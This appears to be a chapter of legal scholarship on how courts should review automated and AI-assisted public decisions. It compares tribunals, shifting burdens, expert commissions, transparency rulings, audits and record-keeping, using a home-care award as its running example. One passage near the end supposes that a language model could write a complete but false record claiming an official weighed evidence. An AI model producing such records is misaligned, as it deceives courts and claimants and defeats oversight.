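In public law, the legislature decides who has the power to choose, whether or not the claimant consents. Courts defer to a private decision-maker only because the parties agreed to let it decide. That is often weak consent, since an employee seldom negotiates her health plan. An employer could reply that people are bound by contracts they have not read, and that no one who joins a plan knows who will handle her claims or what tools they will use. On this view, not knowing that a model will be used on her claims matters no more than not knowing the claims handler's name.

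The reply works if the model merely helps someone decide, but not if the contract promised the opposite. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the Lokken plaintiffs say that their premiums paid for a claims-review service, and that they would not have paid as much had they known that nH Predict would replace it. According to *Memorandum Opinion Order* (2025), members of Humana's Medicare plans contend that they would not have enrolled at all. These are allegations, and anyone suing for a refund has a reason to make them. But people can use the written promise to show that they never agreed to something, without proving what they would have done.

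Telling people about a review system after they have joined a plan does not mean they agreed to it either. Randall Rentsch, one of the two remaining plaintiffs against Cigna, received a denial letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx. He says he learned what it was from ProPublica's article in 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California thought the letter gave him enough warning that he had filed two of his legal claims too late, but held that it did not clearly give him "actual knowledge" of the alleged breach of duty. If the letter did not clearly give him that knowledge, it can hardly show that he consented to PxDx, and by the time he received it he had already joined the plan and been denied his insurance claim.

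Some states do not allow this agreement. California requires a licensed health professional to make any denial based on medical necessity. Drozd observed that Californians can therefore no longer accept review by anyone or anything else in exchange for a lower premium. He relied on a 2009 appellate decision that allowed Montana's insurance commissioner to reject policies containing discretion clauses. These laws deny a choice to customers who might have welcomed a cheaper policy with automated review, but they also protect the larger number who would have got automated review without the discount.

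Suppose the claimant has private home-care insurance, and the insurer's model gives her 22 hours a week when her own doctor recommends 28. If the policy covers the hours "our medical director considers necessary", she agreed to accept a doctor's judgment and has not received one. If it covers the hours "we consider necessary", she agreed to accept the insurer's judgment. The insurer then has a better case if someone there tested how the model treats evening visits and had a reason to accept that treatment, because the insurer exercised some judgment on that point.

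The policy might instead cover "the hours our automated system calculates". If she knew that when she bought it, she clearly agreed to the system. But a court could hold her to the 22 hours without deferring to anyone's judgment. It would be enforcing a formula, as it would if the policy paid a fixed sum for each day in hospital, and it could check for itself whether the system had used the right facts. In England, it could also consider whether the term was fair to a consumer who could not have known, when she signed, how many hours the system would give her.

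## Other standards of review that have been proposed

Under reasonableness review, a court would readily set aside the learned model's award of 8 hours a week to someone who cannot wash or dress alone. But she would have to sue first, and the model would keep making similar awards to people who never do. A less extreme award, such as 22 hours, might also survive review. Judges and scholars have therefore proposed other ways to review automated decisions. Some would have the court apply a stricter test, while others would change who must prove what, or what a public body must do before it can expect deference.

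### A fresh decision

The most direct alternative is to have someone decide the case again. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, for example, can usually replace a federal agency's decision with the one it considers "correct or preferable". Such a tribunal would decide how many hours of care the claimant should have. She would give evidence about her falls and her daughter's visits, and nobody would have to prove anything about the model. The tribunal might award her 26 hours whether the original decision gave her 8 or 22.

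When a tribunal decides a matter afresh, the argument for deference is unnecessary because an identifiable tribunal member makes the choice and can explain it. But a legislature has to give the tribunal this power, which a court normally lacks on judicial review.

The cost depends on how many people appeal. A panel that hears three cases a day, 200 days a year, can decide 600 appeals a year, enough for 5% of the home-care body's 12,000 annual claims. If 30% of claimants appealed, the tribunal would need six panels.

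A tribunal also corrects only the cases that reach it. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that then heard Australian welfare appeals, decided in several Robodebt cases that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not appeal or change the scheme, which kept using averaged income until late 2019.

### Scrutiny that rises with opacity

A claimant who relies on judicial review must prove that the decision was unlawful. Tomlinson, Sheridan and Harkens, in *Judicial Review Evidence in the Era of the Digital State*, explain how opacity makes this harder. One of their examples is the scheme that let EU citizens stay in Britain after Brexit. Software sent an applicant's name, date of birth and national insurance number to the tax and benefits departments, looked for evidence of residence, and returned a pass, a partial pass or a fail. The Home Office did not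 keep the data from the automated checks. Applicants who did not pass had to send more evidence without knowing what the software had found.

Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that courts could adjust "the standard" to the nature and extent of a system's opacity. They are discussing the burden and standard of proof, so they seem to mean how much evidence of an error a claimant needs. Sales repeats the suggestion but applies it to the standard of review, meaning how demanding a test the decision must pass.

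The two versions could produce different results for the 22 hours. If the claimant found five people like her and discovered that repeated falls made no difference to their awards, a court that lowered the standard of proof might accept those five cases as enough, because the body had withheld the rest. A court that raised the standard of review might reject the 22 hours even without the five cases, because the body had not justified them. The 8 hours would fail under both versions, as they do now.

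Either change would protect claimants when the second premise is in doubt, because a court that could not tell whether an outcome was defensible would no longer give the body the benefit of the doubt. However, the court would have to measure opacity before it knew which standard to apply, and opacity has several causes. Stricter review gives a body with a secret points table a useful incentive to publish it, but a body whose model nobody understands can only replace the model or risk losing. A language model that writes reasons may also look less opaque than it is.

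### The burden of explanation

Sales more specifically proposes that, where there are signs of systemic fault in an automated system, the court could require the public body to explain how the system works and what results it produces beyond the claimant's own case, because the claimant lacks this information. He compares this to a 2023 case in which a campaign group said that an order to provide money for the other side's costs would end its environmental claim. The argument failed because the group told the court nothing about supporters who might have paid.

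English courts have already moved some way in this direction. Tomlinson and colleagues cite *Savva* (2010), in which the Court of Appeal held that a London council had to explain the mathematical tool it used to calculate personal care budgets. The court accepted that this would burden the council, but called it "what simple fairness requires". In *Ames* (2018), the High Court held that the Legal Aid Agency could not keep secret the calculator it used to work out the fee it offered a barrister.

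One award of 8 hours might be an isolated mistake. But if an advice charity collected a dozen letters that awarded fewer than 10 hours to people who could not wash alone, a court could ask the body to account for the pattern. The body would have to find out how often it made such awards and why. If it could not explain the pattern, the court could infer that the system was at fault, and people whose awards were less obviously wrong could rely on that inference too.

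The explanation would help the court with the second premise. It would also hold an official responsible for the system, although this does not mean that the official chose the claimant's hours. The threshold is the weak point, because claimants need signs of a fault before they can obtain the information that would reveal it. Sales would ease this problem by applying the duty of candour before a claim starts and extending the usual three-month time limit more readily. He also suggests that courts group similar cases.

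A successful challenge could cast doubt on thousands of earlier decisions. Sales wants courts to devise orders that give a public body time to correct an expensive and generally effective system without scrapping it. That would limit the disruption, but some people would be left with wrong awards until the system was corrected.

### An expert commission

In a 2019 lecture that Tomlinson and colleagues quote, Sales suggested that a court could send a system's code to an "algorithm commission" or an independent expert for a neutral evaluation. By 2025, Sales mentioned the idea only in a footnote, as an option for possible systemic faults. Dutch administrative courts already use something similar in environmental and planning disputes, where an independent foundation called STAB advises them on technical questions.

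A commission could run the claimant's file with and without her falls and tell the court whether the 8 hours changed. She would not have to pay for an expert, and the judge would not have to choose between the parties' experts. The legal test would stay the same, but the court would have better evidence for the second premise.

The commission would need funding, and cases would take longer. A judge who cannot follow the report might also defer to the commission instead of the public body. The commission can measure how much evening visits reduce an award, but it has no authority to decide what the reduction should be.

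### Williams's more exact administrative law

Williams would keep the existing grounds of review but have courts apply them with more technical knowledge and, in places, less deference. She argues that courts will have to decide which measure of a system's performance matters for each legal question.

Suppose a statute gives urgent care to anyone at serious risk of falling, and 100 of 1,000 claimants are at such risk. Tool A misses 40 of them and wrongly flags 20 other people, so it is 94% accurate. Tool B misses 10 and wrongly flags 110, so it is 88% accurate. A body that chose Tool A for its accuracy would leave 30 more at-risk people without urgent care than if it had chosen Tool B. Under Williams's approach, a court could ask why the body preferred overall accuracy when the statute's purpose was to protect people from falls.

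She would also qualify the rule in *Tesco* that the decision-maker decides how much weight to give a relevant consideration. If a system has a particularly bad effect on one group of people, she thinks courts might require the public body to take that effect into account, even if equality law does not protect the group. She also asks whether a correlation can be a relevant consideration. A marketing company found that HP Sauce was the favourite brand of people who voted for Brexit. If a decision depended on how a person had voted, a model might predict the vote quite well from the person's shopping, but few people would accept a choice of sauce as a reason for the decision.

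Williams would hold public bodies responsible for choices made early in a system's design. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition, partly because the force had not checked whether the supplier's software was biased. Two people reviewed each match before anyone acted on it, but the court did not accept that this made up for the missing check.

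Williams's approach to rationality is also stricter than the usual one. English courts have sometimes struck down measures that could not achieve their aim or that did more harm than good. She would use those cases to challenge systems that help cause the outcomes they predict. For example, a tool might recommend prison for people it predicts will reoffend, when imprisonment itself makes reoffending more likely.

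A court following Williams would look beyond the figure of 8 hours and ask how the body had tested the model, which errors it had tried to avoid, and whether staff could depart from the result. English courts have accepted care-budget tools partly because they were "only a starting point", whereas the home-care body adopted its model's figure unchanged. The answers to these questions matter mainly for the third premise, because they would show whether the body itself made the policy choices in the system. The drawback is that judges would review more of those choices, because a rule-based system forces someone to write down what an official might have settled without much thought, and a judge can then examine each choice. Williams considers this loss of deference justified.

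### Openness as a condition of validity

Courts in Italy and the Netherlands have required more openness. The Italian cases arose from a 2015 national recruitment plan that used software to assign teachers to schools. The software sent some teachers to provinces far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they had asked for, and nobody could explain why.

In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for a group of these teachers (judgment 2270). It treated the algorithm itself as an administrative act, so the public must be able to learn who designed it, how they built it, how it sets priorities and which data it uses. The court also kept a form of reasonableness review, in which a judge must be able to check the whole process, from building the software to entering the data, and only then ask whether the rule the software applies is logical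 and reasonable.

In the April judgment, the court saw automation as suitable mainly for standardised tasks that involve no discretion. In December 2019 it said that public bodies could also use algorithms for discretionary decisions (judgment 8472), provided that people can know an automated process is in use and understand its logic, a person can check and overrule the result, and the system does not discriminate. It was impossible to understand how the software had assigned the posts, and the court held that this was enough to invalidate the procedure. It also rejected trade secrecy as an excuse, because a company that supplies tools for exercising public power must accept the transparency that comes with it.

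Under the Italian approach, a court would set aside the 8 hours without asking whether 8 was defensible, and it would set aside an unexplained 22 as well. The public body would have to prove that its system was understandable, and the claimant would not have to find the error. This protects the second premise, because courts would not defer where it cannot be tested, and the power to overrule the system helps with the fourth. However, a public body might have to give up a model that is more accurate than its officials. Italy has since written similar conditions into its 2023 code on public contracts. Its 2025 law on artificial intelligence allows public bodies to use AI only to support decisions, and makes a human official solely responsible for them.

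The Dutch case concerned AERIUS, software that calculated how much nitrogen a farm or factory would deposit on protected natural areas. Environmental groups challenged permits that public authorities had given to livestock farms in reliance on the software. In May 2017 the Dutch Council of State warned that such software could become a "black box" and leave the two sides in unequal positions. It held that the authorities had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the calculation completely, in good time and without being asked, so that opponents could challenge them and a court could review them.

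The Dutch Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in 2018 to automated tax valuations of homes. In 2019 the Council of State struck down the nitrogen programme on environmental grounds, not because of the software.

AERIUS used scientific formulas that specialists could dispute once they had the assumptions. If the home-care body published its training data and test results, the claimant could discover that the old files seldom mentioned falls, but she still would not know why her own award was 8 hours. Williams observes that France's rule requiring public bodies to publish their source code has the same limit when applied to learned models.

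### Deference to verified audits

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American agencies earn deference by having their systems audited. Caputo thinks agencies need complex methods to solve complex problems, but that this complexity prevents courts, Congress and the public from overseeing them. Past reforms added records and procedures until those also became hard to follow. Federal agencies now report 3,611 uses of AI, of which 445 are officially "high-impact".

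Each agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" on any system it relied on. The dossier would record the system's purpose and training data, how well it performs for different groups, how testers tried to make it fail, every later change, and which officials are responsible. Independent auditors would check the agency's work. If a court found that the agency had met the audit standards, it would presume that the technical parts of the decision were reasonable, and a challenger would have to identify a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed. Otherwise, the court would review the decision more sceptically.

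Coglianese and Lehr would also have courts look at design and testing, but Caputo adds outside verification and makes deference depend on it. He would require notice and an explanation when an update materially changes a system's results, its reasoning or its effect on a particular group. Suppose one home-care claimant in ten has evening visitors, and an update cuts those claimants' awards from 24 hours to 19. The average award across all claimants falls only from 20 hours to 19.5, but the body has in effect rewritten its rule on family help.

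The award of 8 hours shows where the proposal could go wrong. A model that is accurate on average might pass its audit and still produce that figure. If a court treated the award as a technical matter, it would start with a presumption against the claimant. She could rebut the presumption by pointing to the file, and a careful court would apply it only to how the model was built and tested, because the number of hours the statute allows is a legal question that the audit does not settle.

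Audits would therefore give a court better evidence about the system, but they only partly support the second premise. The dossier would also identify someone accountable for the system. It would not show that the body chosen by the legislature had decided how much weight to give falls. Caputo himself warns that AI can hide value judgments that belong to the democratic process.

The auditors need money and independence. Caputo would combine audit units inside agencies with inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and perhaps a central reviewer in the White House budget office. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v Slaughter* that Congress could no longer protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. An auditor the president can dismiss may hesitate to fail a system the president wants, so the plan would depend heavily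 on the auditors who work for Congress.

### Checks after deployment

An audit at launch can miss faults that appear later. *Machine Rulemaking* doubts that reviewing a model's design can keep its results rational, and proposes oversight for as long as an American agency uses the model to carry out a rule. The agency would have to publish annual reports on its current models, with their error rates, statistics on their decisions and any strange results. People could then challenge the agency's decision to keep using a model, and the court would consider those reports as well as the original evidence.

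In the example of the disability model that starts to delay only people called Daniel, the first annual report would probably expose the pattern. If the agency carried on anyway, a claimant could argue that this was arbitrary. She would still have to prove it, but she could use the agency's own figures. The proposal relies on people being much better at recognising an absurd result than at predicting one.

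A yearly decision to keep the model would also give an accountable official a choice to defend, which helps with the fourth premise for the system as a whole but does less for an individual. The home-care claimant's 8 hours would be one entry among 12,000, and a report that gave only averages would hide it. Even a report that listed every award below 10 hours might come out a year after she needed the care.

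Congress could create these duties, but *Machine Rulemaking* calls this unlikely. Under existing law, people could ask for regular reports when an agency proposes a rule, and the agency would have to give a reasonable answer. They could also later petition the agency to repeal the rule and sue if it refused, but courts review such refusals very deferentially. Courts might intervene if a model had plainly broken down, but by then the agency would probably want to stop using it.

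### Records built for review

All of these proposals depend on the records the public body has kept. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that explanations of a model are too narrow, because many faults begin elsewhere, such as in the purpose someone chose for it or the assumptions of the people using it. They propose dividing the process into stages, from commissioning a system to investigating its effects, and keeping suitable records at each one. Organisations sometimes hide information deliberately, but Cobbe and colleagues point out that staff may also fail to record something because they don't realise a reviewer will need it.

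They also warn against recording everything. A claimant who receives 10,000 pages of computer logs may be no better informed than one who receives nothing, and the logs may expose other people's private data.

Their framework leaves the form of the records open. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes one for individual decisions. Brandes, an independent researcher, does not claim that his records would satisfy any law. In his view, a record is sufficient if it is true and if someone who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see the limits of what it establishes, work through it again or learn why that is impossible, and challenge it. He derives ten questions from these four uses, including who decided, under which rule, on what material, and where a challenge should go.

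Software can check only some of this. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records and tested them with the basic format check he had designed earlier. It caught all 51 versions from which he had deleted a compulsory part, and none of the other 113. He wrote further checks to find the rest, but a false record that is complete and consistent passes them all. He also tried his questions on the format in which online platforms report their content decisions to an EU database. It had no place for four of the ten answers, including how to challenge the decision. In 25 real reports, the free text supplied any of those four answers only twice. (A language model graded the reports and Brandes checked its grades, so the count is provisional.)

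An accurate record of the 8-hour award would show that the model produced the figure, that staff adopted it unchanged, and that nobody knew how much the falls had affected it. A judge could quickly set the award aside on that record. But a language model could instead write that an official had weighed the falls and found them minor. That record might cover every question and still be false, so a court would need evidence from outside the record, such as logs that the body could not alter.

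Good records help test the second and fourth premises, but they cannot make either true. Keeping them takes staff time and can change behaviour in unwelcome ways. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom had seen colleagues adjust or falsify records that might later be used to hold them to account.

### What current law requires

Legislation gives people some information about automated decisions, but it mostly leaves open how far a court should defer to them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract of €10 a month after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how her data had been used, and that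 a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claimed trade secrecy, a court or regulator would have to see the material and weigh the company's interest against hers. The same court had ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, so an official's sign-off does not always take a decision outside these rules.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers only certain decisions based on high-risk systems, which include those public authorities use to grant or reduce essential benefits. A scoring table written entirely by people probably falls outside the Act, though the data regulation may still apply to it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law in force since 27 July 2026 has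 postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The right to an explanation is in a different part of the Act from those duties, but it depends on the high-risk category, so it is uncertain how much people can use it before those dates.

In 2021, when Williams was writing, a British public body generally needed specific legal authority to make a significant decision about someone by computer alone. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed that general restriction with effect from February 2026. The body must still tell the person about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. The stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, so the home-care body would normally need the claimant's explicit consent, or legal authority and a substantial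 public interest, before relying on the model alone. A decision also counts as automated under the Act if no person was meaningfully involved, so a routine signature on the 8 hours would not avoid the rule.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, last amended in June 2025, requires federal departments to assess a system's likely impact before using it and to publish the result. Departments must also give people a meaningful explanation, and a person must make the final decision at the two highest of four impact levels. The directive is government policy, not a statute, and it would not bind a provincial home-care programme. It sets no standard of review, though a court might treat a breach as a sign that a decision was unreasonable.

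Australia is further behind. At the end of 2024 the federal government consulted on a general legal framework for automated decisions, which the royal commission on Robodebt had recommended, but the framework still appears to be a proposal. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change to the Privacy Act will require agencies and companies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. The claimant could then learn from the policy that software had used her health records to set her hours, but not why she got 8 hours.
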